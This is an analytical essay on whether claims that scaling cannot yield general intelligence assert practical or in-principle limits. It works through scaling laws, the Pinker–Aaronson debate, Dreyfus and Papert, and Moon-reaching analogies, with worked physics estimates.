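# Practical and in-principle limits in arguments that scaling cannot produce general intelligence

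## What is being scaled, and two kinds of limit

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which layered networks of simple calculating units learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Its best-known products are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers have improved these models largely by scaling, which means giving a learning system more parameters, data or computation while keeping the method the same. Researchers have long disagreed about whether scaling can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning ability at or above human level across most cognitive tasks.

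Critics who think scaling cannot produce general intelligence often use comparisons such as piling up chairs to reach the Moon. Such a comparison can mean either that reaching the goal would take too many resources or that no amount of scaling would ever reach it. These claims need different evidence, so showing that the resources required are too great does not show that scaling could never work.

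### How a network learns

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Numbers that represent a text or an image go in, each layer multiplies and adds them using stored values, and other numbers come out. The stored values are the network's parameters, or weights, and the largest models have a trillion or more. The architecture is the fixed design that determines which computations the network performs, in what order and to what depth.

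*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how training sets a language model's parameters. They start at random values, so the first predictions are worthless. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The training program compares those probabilities with the token that came next and computes a penalty, called the loss. It then works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter affected the loss, and adjusts each one slightly to make the real text more likely. The process repeats over trillions of tokens.

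If a model gave the true next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −log₂ p bits. That is one bit for a probability of a half, three bits for an eighth, and zero for a probability of one. The average over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss. Researchers often quote it as perplexity, which for a loss in bits is 2 raised to that average. A model with a loss of two bits has a perplexity of four, the same as guessing among four equally likely tokens. To find out whether a model has done more than memorize its training text, researchers measure the loss on text kept out of training.

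Three quantities can grow in this procedure, namely the number of parameters, the amount of data, and compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Each token normally passes through the whole network, so compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text therefore takes about a hundred times the compute.

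Scaling does not change the architecture, the loss or the rule for adjusting parameters. In practice the boundary is less sharp, because engineers usually add layers when they add parameters. Algorithmic progress, meaning a better method that gets the same result from less computation, is not scaling. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, estimates the gains from such progress at about threefold a year over the past decade, and possibly higher recently. The original recipe also does not include reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Adding that stage to a text predictor changes the method, while spending more computation on a stage already in place is scaling. This distinction matters more now because, according to Genewein and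 colleagues, the later stages have begun to use more computation than the first one, pretraining. An argument against enlarging a pure text predictor may therefore not apply to the systems that developers now build.

### The scaling law

In 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss of language models falls along a regular curve as model size, data or computation grows. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, a factor of ten million. The simplest version of such a scaling law is

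L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−α)

L is the prediction error, in practice the cross-entropy loss on unseen text, and C is the computation spent on training. L₀ is the floor that the error approaches as C grows. The positive constant a sets the size of the avoidable error, the part above the floor, and its value depends on the units used for C. The positive exponent α sets how fast this error shrinks as C grows.

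In many experiments on language models α is small, so multiplying the computation many times reduces error only modestly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, treats the formula as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem, because different experimental regimes give different slopes. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) concedes that it is still unclear why the loss follows a power law at all. Anyone who extends the curve far beyond the measured range to predict success or failure is relying on a regularity without an agreed explanation.

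No budget, however large, removes the floor. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies it with the uncertainty that remains in the answer once everything in the input is known. Suppose a text reads "she rolled the die and got a", and nothing earlier indicates the result. Six continuations are equally likely, so no predictor can average a loss below log₂ 6, about 2.6 bits. A human reader can do no better, so a floor of this kind cannot show that machines must fall short of people.

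A fitted floor can also be misleading, since an apparent limit to scaling one resource may reflect a shortage of another. If engineers enlarge a model but keep its training text fixed, the error levels off above the true floor because the model has too little data. More text would lower it again.

More important for the dispute over AGI, L measures prediction error, not general intelligence, though the two are related. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of data, and proposes perplexity as a shared measure of progress. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Models with similar pretraining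 loss can therefore differ widely in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Other comparisons suggest the same. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets OpenAI's figures as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. A change in how the models split text into tokens may make that comparison less reliable. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a composite index of capabilities still rose about half as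 fast as those of the best downloadable models.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. They plot loss against release date, so their curve combines the effects of larger budgets and better methods and doesn't give a new value for α.

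Optimists and critics therefore both need a second premise, linking levels of loss to abilities, to get from the scaling law to a conclusion about AGI. A small exponent means that reducing error takes a large increase in scale, but it does not determine how low the error has to be for general intelligence.

### For every budget, or for none that we can obtain

"Scaling cannot do it" can mean two things, which differ in their quantifiers (phrases like "for every" and "there is some"). Let S(B) mean that the named system reaches the goal when given budget B, an amount of a named resource such as computation.

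- An in-principle limit: for every finite B, S(B) is false.
- A practical limit: there is some finite B for which S(B) is true, but nobody can obtain that much in the period under discussion.

Coins illustrate both kinds of limit. Someone with only ten-pence pieces cannot pay exactly 25 pence at a machine that gives no change, however many coins they have, because every multiple of ten ends in a zero. This is an in-principle limit, but adding a single five-pence piece removes it, so the definition has to name the system. The same person could in theory buy a million-pound house with ten-pence pieces, but would need ten million of them, weighing about 65 tonnes. This is a practical limit, because the only obstacle is getting enough coins.

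Nobody could establish the first limit by trying. A person who had failed with three coins, then thirty, then three thousand would still have no proof. The remark about zeros proves the limit because it applies to any number of coins. Establishing the second limit requires arithmetic and some knowledge of what people can obtain, and the answer may change from one decade to the next.

### Grades of impossibility

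Between "no budget" and "no budget we have" lie several grades, and critics of scaling move among them easily.

| Grade | Example | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out by mathematics | A program that decides correctly, for every program, whether it will ever stop | Nothing, while the definitions stand |
| Ruled out by physical law | A reply within a year to a message sent to the nearest star | A revision of physics |
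| Intractable | The best setting of 300 interacting switches, found by trying them all | A shortcut, or a willingness to accept a good approximate answer |
| Unaffordable | A training run that costs more than the world produces in a year | Cheaper hardware, better methods, more money |
| Not yet worked out | A model that goes on learning from experience as people do | Research |

The mathematical grade is an in-principle limit, and the grade that covers a lack of resources is a practical limit. Physical law produces both kinds. No amount of computation can get a signal to a star and back faster than light, which is an in-principle limit. A calculation that needs more energy than the observable universe contains faces a practical limit, because the energy it needs is finite, even though that much will never be available. When nobody has worked out how to solve a problem, there is not yet a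 system to put into S(B), so the apparent limit is a gap in knowledge.

Genewein and colleagues list physics, complexity theory (the study of how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size) and logic among the limits that would apply even to a superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans. They add that one can rarely tell from these limits whether a particular ability, such as curing ageing, is possible.

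Intractability is hard to classify as either a practical or an in-principle limit. Suppose a control panel has n on-off switches that affect one another, and the only way to find the best setting is to try all 2ⁿ. With 30 switches, there are about a billion settings, which a computer can easily test. With 100, a machine testing a billion billion settings a second would need some 40,000 years. With 300, there are more settings than atoms in the observable universe. A machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more switches in the same time.

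For any number of switches, some budget is enough, but no single budget is enough for every number of switches. A critic can therefore truthfully describe the problem as solvable or as hopeless, depending on which fact they emphasize. A proof of intractability supports a claim about AGI only if AGI would have to solve the large cases, which people do not solve either, at least not exactly.

The bounds are also weaker than they sound. Many concern the worst case, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate methods often do well with far less computation than the worst case requires. Chess programs, for example, play superbly by searching selectively, although brute-force search fails. Some bounds rest on conjectures, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly that the time needed to solve certain basic logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Genewein and colleagues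 mention candidate refutations of it that AI systems produced in 2026. Even if one is correct, those puzzles could still take a great deal of computation to solve.

### Pinker's objection and Aaronson's reply

In June 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated whether larger successors to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would approach AGI. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains Pinker's essay, Aaronson's answer and Pinker's rejoinder. They disagreed more about what kind of question they were discussing than about GPT-3.

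Pinker thought the question "ill-conceived" because he found the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He reasoned that if intelligence is a mechanism and not magic, it must consist of using information to reach some goal in some environment. A basketball tactic that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose. Goals have to come from outside the system, and no physical system knows every law of the world it inhabits. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will build better and better gadgets without ever arriving at a general one. On this view, the word "goal" in S(B) has no definite content, so S(B) is neither true nor false at any budget. This is an objection to the question, not a limit on scaling, though a reader could easily mistake it for one.

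Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition. He offered a case that almost anyone would recognise, a simulated Einstein who thinks a thousand times faster, and concluded that once something would plainly count, whether anyone can build it is "merely" an engineering question. He left that question open, writing that one could consistently hold that progress so far had covered none of the distance and that the goal was millennia away, if reachable at all. His argument addresses the charge of meaninglessness and does not estimate what building such a system would require.

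Pinker also argued that making a search faster by a constant factor helps little when the space to search grows exponentially, as he thought the space of scientific theories does. The arithmetic is right, as the switches show. But this is an objection only to raw speed, and Aaronson replied that his example already included Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts.

A month later, in the second round of the debate, which Aaronson (2022) introduced in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker allowed that one could define superintelligence, as one can define a perpetual motion machine or a square circle, but denied that it was coherent "in the sense of being physically realizable". Aaronson replied that a square circle is a contradiction, whereas a perpetual motion machine is something we would recognise if we saw it, but physics forbids it. If superintelligence is like the machine,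 he asked, why should the human brain, limited by the birth canal and a tight energy supply, be anywhere near the physical maximum, or was Pinker simply predicting that superintelligence would not arrive for thousands of years?

Aaronson seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange. Perpetual motion violates known laws of thermodynamics, and Pinker named no law that a superintelligence would violate. Pinker's better point is that nobody had described the mechanism, which makes superintelligence an unsolved problem.

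The grades also help show which of Pinker's remarks later events can bear on. He observed in 2022 that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or to write articles and legal briefs, except to show off how well it could imitate one. That was a fact about one model at one date. Four years later, Genewein and colleagues could cite AI runs that constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. These results don't refute Pinker's conceptual objection, because he can count each one as another excellent gadget.

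Pinker's objection needs a conceptual answer, and there are several. Andrew Gauthier, a reader commenting on the first exchange, remarked that the same basketball player can devise tactics for different sets of rules, and also drive a car and mind a child. Pinker had also written that no logician ever outlined a normative model of general intelligence, but a more formal reply existed well before the debate. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. An idealised agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible score. The definition shows that the concept can be made precise, but nobody can use it as a test because no computer can calculate either the score or AIXI's behaviour. AIXI also comes first only on the weighted average, not in every environment, which partly supports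 Pinker.

Looser definitions are easier to apply. In the same comment thread, the computer scientist Boaz Barak suggested a system that could be an above-average worker in 80% of professions, starting with those that people can do remotely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that match or outperform people at most economically valuable work across many fields. Either definition would make S(B) specific enough to be true or false. Agreeing on a definition would not end the disagreement, though. The RAND study finds that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

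## Finding the claim inside the analogy of chairs and the Moon

The pile of chairs is one of several analogies in which someone tries to reach the Moon by unsuitable means, such as a tree, a ladder or an aeroplane. To tell whether such an analogy implies a practical or an in-principle limit, a reader has to work out what stops the attempt, then ask whether anything known would stop a learning system in the same way.

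### Trees and ladders

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) objected to the AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman defining progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree had made tangible progress toward flying to the Moon. His brother Stuart, an engineer, had a version with a monkey. *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"* (White, 2019) traces that version to a 2007 article by Hubert Dreyfus.

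This mistake is called the first-step fallacy, a term that Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, credits to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It is the assumption that an early success lies on a continuous path to the goal, so that any improvement brings the goal nearer. Bar-Hillel saw it in machine translation, where researchers solved many problems in the first year or so and came to feel that they would soon have a working system. He pointed out that they had solved the simplest problems and that the few remaining ones were very hard. Mitchell finds the same assumption in how people described GPT-3 and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as steps toward general AI.

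Later versions of the analogy use ladders. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that the field is "mostly chasing ladders to the moon". In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks also starts from the ladder story, then replaces it with a more detailed one about aircraft. Nobody seems to have established who first used chairs in the analogy.

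All these images correctly show that steady improvement on a measure does not guarantee reaching a goal, even when the measure is the distance to that goal. The man in the tree gets closer to the Moon with every branch he climbs, but his chance of reaching it stays at zero. In the same way, a falling curve of prediction error records improvement but does not guarantee that scaling will produce general intelligence.

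It is less clear how often AI researchers commit the fallacy. An online reply to Mitchell, *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, accepts that the fallacy is real but argues that narrow advances carry over more than she allows. For example, DeepMind moved quickly from AlphaGo, which played only Go, to MuZero, which also learned Atari video games. The reply also guesses that chess amounts to 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 to 1%, which would put GPT-3 three factors of ten above chess and two below general intelligence. But those percentages assume that chess, GPT-3 and general intelligence lie on a single scale, which Dreyfus and Mitchell deny.

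The image can also be used against very different methods because it contains no premise about them. Dreyfus used it against programs that followed hand-written rules. Decades later, a reader commenting on one of Marcus's newsletters used it against systems that learn from data, which is nearly the opposite method.

### What stops a pile of chairs

If each chair adds 0.9 metres to the pile and weighs 5 kilograms, how many chairs are needed depends on the distance to the Moon. This averages 384,400 kilometres from centre to centre, which would take about 430 million chairs, or slightly fewer from surface to surface. They would weigh just over 2 million tonnes, roughly a thousandth of the wood the world cuts in a year, so the supply of wood would not limit the pile.

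The strength of wood is. A column of constant thickness crushes its own base when it reaches the height

h = σ/(ρg)

where σ is the pressure that the material can bear, ρ is its density and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Wood pressed along the grain can bear about 40 million pascals and has a density of about 600 kilograms per cubic metre, which gives a height of 6.8 kilometres. The thickness of the column does not appear in the formula, because doubling the cross-section doubles both the weight and the area that carries it. Real chairs do rather worse. Four legs, each 4 centimetres square, could support about 26 tonnes, so the bottom chair would give way under some 5,200 others, less than 5 kilometres up.

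The pile would fall over long before that. A solid wooden post 45 centimetres square, about the width of a seat, starts to buckle under its own weight at around 60 metres, and loose chairs would topple sooner. A wider post could stand taller, but it would have to be more than 500 metres across to reach 6.8 kilometres without buckling, and at that height it would crush its base.

Even if the wood were unbreakable, the pile could not reach the Moon. A pile on the equator turns with the Earth once a day. Above about 35,800 kilometres, the height at which geostationary satellites orbit, the outward effect of that rotation exceeds the pull of gravity, so a loose chair placed any higher would fly off. The builders would reach this height after some 40 million chairs, with more than nine-tenths of the distance still to go. If the pile somehow continued to the Moon's distance, its top would move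 at about 28 kilometres a second, compared with about one for the Moon.

Crushing and rotation both set in-principle limits, because adding more chairs cannot overcome either. But each limit holds only for a particular construction. Nailing the chairs together would keep the upper ones from flying off, although the joined chairs would then have to withstand being pulled apart. The crushing limit of 6.8 kilometres applies to a column of constant thickness, and a tower that widens toward the bottom can go higher.

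The area of the base grows very quickly with height, multiplying by about 2.7 for every 6.8 kilometres. A tower 100 kilometres high, which is where space conventionally begins, with a top of one square metre would need a base of two square kilometres. It would take about 8 billion tonnes of wood, roughly four years of the world's harvest, so the limit at this height is practical, provided the builders could keep the tower from buckling or blowing over. To reach 35,800 kilometres, even allowing for weaker gravity higher up, the base would need about 10³¹⁵ times the area of the top. The formula still gives a finite number, but the observable universe is not wide enough to hold such a base.

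The Moon can still be reached by other means. Rockets get there because they push against their own exhaust and need no support from below, so the limit applies only to climbing on chairs. Dreyfus made the same point about his comparison of AI with alchemy. He noted that people did eventually turn lead into gold and had already touched the Moon (an uncrewed probe had hit it in 1959), but only after they gave up the alchemists' methods and worked at the level of chemistry or of the atomic nucleus.

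We know from mechanics that chairs fail and rockets succeed. Someone who knew nothing about crushing strength or orbits would find the analogy just as vivid but couldn't learn from it which method works.

### Similar pictures, different limits

These analogies leave out why a method can't reach the Moon, so two that look alike can describe different kinds of limit. The aircraft and gunpowder analogies are a good pair to compare.

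In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a debate between an invented Skeptic and Believer. The Skeptic correctly says that no amount of jet fuel will get an aeroplane to the Moon. This is an in-principle limit on adding fuel, because wings need air for lift and jet engines need the oxygen in air to burn fuel. The air becomes too thin for both within a few tens of kilometres of the ground, and a larger tank only makes the plane heavier.

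Some critics compare deep learning to a packed tube of gunpowder, which they say will never get anyone to space. Gunpowder, however, contains saltpetre, which supplies oxygen, so it burns perfectly well in a vacuum. How much of it a rocket would need follows from the rocket equation,

m₀/m₁ = e^(v/u)

where m₀ is the mass at launch, m₁ the mass left when the fuel has gone, v the speed gained and u the speed of the exhaust. Reaching the Moon takes about 11 kilometres a second, and the exhaust of a gunpowder rocket leaves at about one at best. The launch mass is then e¹¹, or roughly 60,000 tonnes for every tonne delivered, and a good deal more in practice because the rocket must also carry its casings. Nobody would build it, but the obstacle is cost. On paper it weighs far less than the pile of chairs.

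A second gunpowder comparison is that bigger charges never led to the atomic bomb. This is historically correct, since physicists needed new principles. Whether gunpowder could do the same job depends on the job. About 20,000 tonnes of it would release as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. But if one aircraft of the period also had to carry the bomb, adding powder would work against that goal by making the bomb heavier.

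Gunpowder also differs from a learning system in that piling up more of it does not help anyone design a better explosive. Patel's Believer, by contrast, expects millions of copies of a future model to improve the software that trains the next one. That improvement would be algorithmic progress, so even if scaling helped to produce it, the claim that scaling alone is not enough would still stand.

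Brooks's version of the analogy includes both a practical and an in-principle limit. In it, AI research from 1956 onward produced balloons, kites and gliders, deep learning supplied an engine light enough for powered flight, and human-level intelligence is on the Moon. He says a hundred years of improvement to the present architecture will not reach it, because that will take rockets, which work on different principles. He adds that nobody knows how much gravity the rockets must overcome. On a planet as dense as Earth but with twice its diameter, chemical rockets probably could not reach orbit, and with four times the diameter they might never be enough.

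Wings cannot reach the Moon even in principle, because they need air. A larger planet sets a practical limit on rockets. The speed needed for orbit grows in proportion to the planet's diameter, so the launch mass of a good chemical rocket rises from about 6 times the final mass on Earth to 36 times on the planet of twice the diameter and about 1,300 times on the largest, before allowing for air resistance. These ratios are finite but soon become hopelessly large, much like the number of settings on the control panel with too many switches.

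A milder comparison is to mountains. When DeepMind released Gato, a single model that could play games, caption pictures and control a robot arm, some people concluded that only scaling remained. O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks* called this at best "a false summit on the right path". Unlike the man at the top of his tree, who has to climb down, a walker on a false summit can reach the goal by walking further. The comparison therefore describes a goal that takes more work than it seemed to.

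### Recovering the claim

To recover a claim from one of these pictures, a reader can match its parts with parts of the learning system.

| In the picture | In a claim about language models |
|---|---|
| Chairs | Parameters, training text or computation |
| Height | Prediction error, or a score on a set of tasks |
| The Moon | A stated definition of general intelligence |
| A column of constant thickness | A fixed architecture and way of training |
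| The crushing strength of wood | A property of that method which no added resource can overcome |

Critics usually fill the first two rows easily but have more trouble with the third. Steven Pinker, who thinks the concept of general intelligence is meaningless, would say that nothing corresponds to the Moon. The last row determines which kind of limit the critic is asserting, and most versions of the analogy leave it blank. The reader should ask which law stops the pile and whether anyone knows of a counterpart for learning systems. If the counterpart is expense, the claim concerns a practical limit, and the critic needs to give an estimate. If it holds no matter how much is spent, the critic needs to give a proof, or at least a mechanism. Without a counterpart, the analogy expresses a belief but gives no reason for it.

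Patel's Skeptic moves quickly from the practical claim to the in-principle one. He begins by saying that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need about 100,000 times more text than developers seem to have. The Believer answers that anyone whose main objection is missing data has conceded that a bigger internet would have been enough to produce a human-level mind. Later the Skeptic says that if the text a person would take in over 20,000 years has not brought models close to human performance, then 2 billion years' worth may not either, and he adds the jet fuel analogy. Two billion is 20,000 times 100,000, so he is now predicting failure even if developers had all the missing text.

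That second claim needs its own support, but the Skeptic argues only that models need an enormous amount of data to reason at a mediocre level, so they must not be generalizing. Slow learning shows that each unit of progress takes a lot of data. It does not show that progress stops, which is what the jet fuel comparison implies. Writing outside the dialogue, Patel thinks it fairly clear that some amount of scaling would work. He compares the possible trouble to fusion power and flying cars, which are possible in theory but have proved too difficult to build. For him the limit, if there is one, is practical. However, he assumes that a model that reached its lowest possible prediction error could do most cognitive work, which a critic may well dispute.

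Brooks writes that we surely know we will not reach human-level intelligence on winged aircraft. We know that real aircraft cannot reach the Moon because we understand lift and combustion, but he names no fact about deep learning corresponding to the thin air that stops them. He also says that nobody yet knows how to build human-level intelligence or how hard it will be. He points out that two centuries ago no one could have argued convincingly either way about whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon. By the same reasoning, no one who doesn't know how human-level intelligence works can be certain that deep learning resembles a winged aircraft rather than an early rocket.

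Brooks admits that he "started with the beliefs" and found an analogy to fit them. His long experience of building robots may make those beliefs worth taking seriously, but the analogy adds no evidence for them. A reader commenting on his post objected that the space between Earth and Moon is empty, whereas useful fragments of minds may lie all the way between present AI and the human level. The reader preferred to compare AI with the synthesis of organic molecules, which people once thought required a vital force but chemists achieved bit by bit. That comparison, too, will seem natural to someone who already holds the belief it supports, in this case that success will come gradually.

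Marcus also makes a narrower point that does not depend on the analogy. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, was never a causal law of the universe, and it did not take computing as far as some people had hoped. Trends in scaling may end too. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the trend as a guarantee, but it does not show that scaling must fail.

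### Dreyfus's candidate for the missing law

Dreyfus asked whether AI research was on a continuum like velocity, where progress gets harder as one nears the speed of light, or faced a discontinuity, like a man climbing a tree to reach the Moon. He then tried to explain what made the path discontinuous.

The velocity example is less simple than he made it sound. Accelerating a spacecraft to 99% of the speed of light takes a finite amount of energy, about six times the energy equivalent of its own mass, but no finite amount can bring it to the speed of light. Growing difficulty is therefore a practical limit if the goal lies short of the barrier and an in-principle limit if the goal is the barrier. A critic who cites diminishing returns has to say which kind of limit they mean.

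Dreyfus himself argued for discontinuity, holding that people rely on three ways of handling information that digital computers lack. People take in things at the edge of awareness without examining them one by one, distinguish the essential from the incidental, and tolerate ambiguity, making a meaning only as precise as the situation requires.

His example was chess. A program has to evaluate positions, so its programmer must define terms such as "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead, who has the initiative and whether a forced mate is available. As the programmer refines the definition, it has to cover more of the position, until danger is defined using factors that are themselves defined in terms of pieces in danger. The program can play crudely with crude definitions, but complete definitions send it into a loop, so it cannot play at all. At that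 point, he wrote, the limit becomes "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice". A human player avoids the loop because he can adjust his definitions.

Unlike the Moon analogies, Dreyfus's argument has a specific method, an obstacle and a reason why more of the same would not help. Dreyfus also said that computers could handle rote association and simple formal tasks such as noughts and crosses, but could manage chess or difficult theorems only to a small extent. He considered everyday activity, including translating natural language and recognizing distorted patterns, "totally intractable" for them.

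Seymour Papert replied to Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology memo. He separated three theses that Dreyfus had conflated: that some limit exists in principle, that the field had stagnated, and that the boundary lay just beyond what programs could already do. He said researchers learn nothing from the first thesis until someone specifies the limit. It could be one that people share, since neither computers nor people can draw a round square.

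Papert's main charge was that when one algorithm failed, Dreyfus concluded that no algorithm could succeed. Dreyfus worried, for instance, about how long a computer would take to find an item in a long list, as though it had to check every entry in turn. A program that keeps the list in alphabetical order can find one name among a million in about twenty steps. Papert also complained that Dreyfus treated whether computers could play chess as a yes-or-no question, when some computers could play to some degree. He wrote that Dreyfus's theory of computation had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Dreyfus did not ask whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better.

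Papert answered the charge of stagnation by comparing AI with aviation. The pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while the engineers who later worked on supersonic airliners solved specialized problems and could not have built an aeroplane on their own. An outsider who counts only finished machines will mistake this for stagnation. But the comparison is no better as evidence than the Moon analogy, because a field that really has stalled may also split into specialized problems. In his remark about capacity, Papert showed that Dreyfus could not infer failure on large machines from failure on small ones, but he did not show that large machines would succeed.

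According to Papert, a chess program beat Dreyfus while his paper was in press. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion. Programmers got round the supposed loop without giving computers any tolerance of ambiguity. Their programs scored positions crudely but searched many moves ahead, which exposed dangers the scores had missed. Dreyfus had considered crude definitions and complete ones, but not crude definitions applied to millions of positions. Computers now also translate natural languages and recognize distorted patterns, so he put the boundary in the wrong place for those tasks as well.

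Part of Dreyfus's argument survives these results, because he aimed it at programs whose rules were all written by hand, and the systems that now translate well learned to do so from examples. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's wish for a computer that would work naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which describes a neural network better than a chess program of the 1960s. But Dreyfus thought such a machine could not be a digital computer, and neural networks run on digital computers. He may have been right that hand-written rules would not reach the goal, but he was wrong to extend that conclusion to everything a digital computer can run.

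A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought that the general considerations in Dreyfus's later book mattered more than its catalogue of boasts and disappointments. Dreyfus also came to separate the general argument from the record of failure. In the introduction to a new edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he wrote that the attempt to produce general intelligence with rules and facts had failed after fifty years, but that this failure did not mean this sort of AI was impossible.

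### A ship stood on its end

The other side can also use the Moon in an analogy. In *Biological Anchors*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander (2022) imagines a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when people will build ships that travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist concludes that a ship as big as the Moon would too. Ships double in length about every 18 years, the *Great Eastern* of 1858 is 200 metres long, and he takes the Moon to be 350 kilometres across, about a tenth of its true diameter. Reaching that size takes 10.8 doublings, which gives a date of 2052. Alexander chose the numbers to match the median date in researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of human-level AI, which extrapolated from computing power.

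Up to this point, the story raises the same objection as the ladder analogy. The scientist has measured size, when progress depended on working out how rockets function. The scientist then replies that one could always stand the ship on its end and climb it into space, and that engineers are only looking for something more efficient. Alexander's serious point is that understanding and computation can partly replace each other. A program could play perfect Go by searching every possible line of play, and someone with no idea how to design a mind could rerun evolution until one appeared. On this view, a better method is a more efficient way to do what brute force could already do, and what looks like an in-principle limit is a practical one.

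The answer fails as mechanics because an iron ship stood on its end would crush its own base if it were more than a few kilometres tall. The computational examples are stronger. Go has a finite number of positions, so a finite search could solve it, although that search is far beyond any computer. Cotra's forecast puts evolution at about 10⁴¹ operations, which is enormous but also finite. Alexander's remaining example, the idealised agent AIXI, differs from these two because it needs infinite computation.

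Even the good examples establish less than an optimist about scaling needs. If simulating evolution would produce general intelligence, then a finite amount of computation can produce it, and a critic cannot claim that computers in general are as unsuited to the task as chairs are to reaching the Moon. But simulating evolution is a different method from training a larger text predictor, so its success would not show that a text predictor could also get there with a finite amount of computation.

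## Stating which system, which resources and which goal

Many disputes about scaling never settle which system the two sides have in mind, let alone how much of what it may use. A loose claim becomes checkable once it has this form:

System S, given resource R up to amount B, will not reach goal G by date T.

Here S means the system itself, whereas S(B) earlier meant its success at budget B. A claim of a practical limit must specify all five terms, since cheaper chips or another decade could make it false. A claim of an in-principle limit includes no date and covers every finite B, but it still depends on S, R and G.

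The remark that language models will never do real science could mean that a model trained only to predict text will not make a publishable discovery at any size. One discovery by such a model would refute this claim, but no number of failures would prove it. The remark could also mean that nobody will be able to afford a model that makes discoveries before 2035. This second claim comes true if no such model exists by then, even if a training run ten times as large as any attempted would have produced one.

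### Changing one term at a time

The system is often the vaguest term. Two modest goals show how much depends on it.

| System | Play a board game better than the people whose games it learned from | Use in March a fact that someone first mentioned in January |
|---|---|---|
| Text predictor alone | Doubtful, because accurate prediction includes predicting mistakes | No, at any budget, once the January conversation has left its input |
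| With reinforcement learning | Yes, because wins and losses can teach it moves that no person played | Still no, if its parameters stay fixed after training |
| With tools and memory | Yes | Yes, if it writes a note and finds it again |
| Any neural network at all | Yes | Nothing known rules it out, since a network could go on training |

A perfect predictor of recorded games would predict blunders as often as people make them, so moves drawn at random from its predictions would be about as good as theirs. Always choosing the most likely move should do somewhat better, because it leaves out individual slips. Reinforcement learning removes this limit but does not help with memory. No training run, however large, can store a fact that nobody has mentioned yet, but a system that keeps notes can easily record the fact when it comes up. Showing that the predictor alone forgets is therefore weak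 evidence about products that keep notes.

"Any neural network at all" is the hardest reading for a critic to defend, because it covers every architecture and training method, including those not yet invented. The critic would also have to explain why the obstacle doesn't apply to the brain, which is also a network of neurons, though of a different kind.

The kind of resource can matter more than the amount. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, an early 2023 essay by the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse, gives an example. A simple, fully connected network can learn to copy numbers written in binary, but if it trains only on odd numbers, it does not copy even ones reliably. Adding even numbers to the training data fixes this, but adding more odd numbers does not, because they all end in 1 and so include no example of a final 0.

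Skalse also shows why resources matter. The example is a program that stores every passage in its training text along with the word that followed, and guesses at random when it meets a passage it has not stored. With enough text and storage, its prediction error falls to the lowest possible level, so it would be false to claim an in-principle limit on its accuracy. But if ordinary text carries about three bits of information per token, there are some 2³⁰⁰ likely passages of 100 tokens, which is too many to store in practice. Skalse concludes that optimists must do more than say that language models will eventually succeed, because the lookup table would too.

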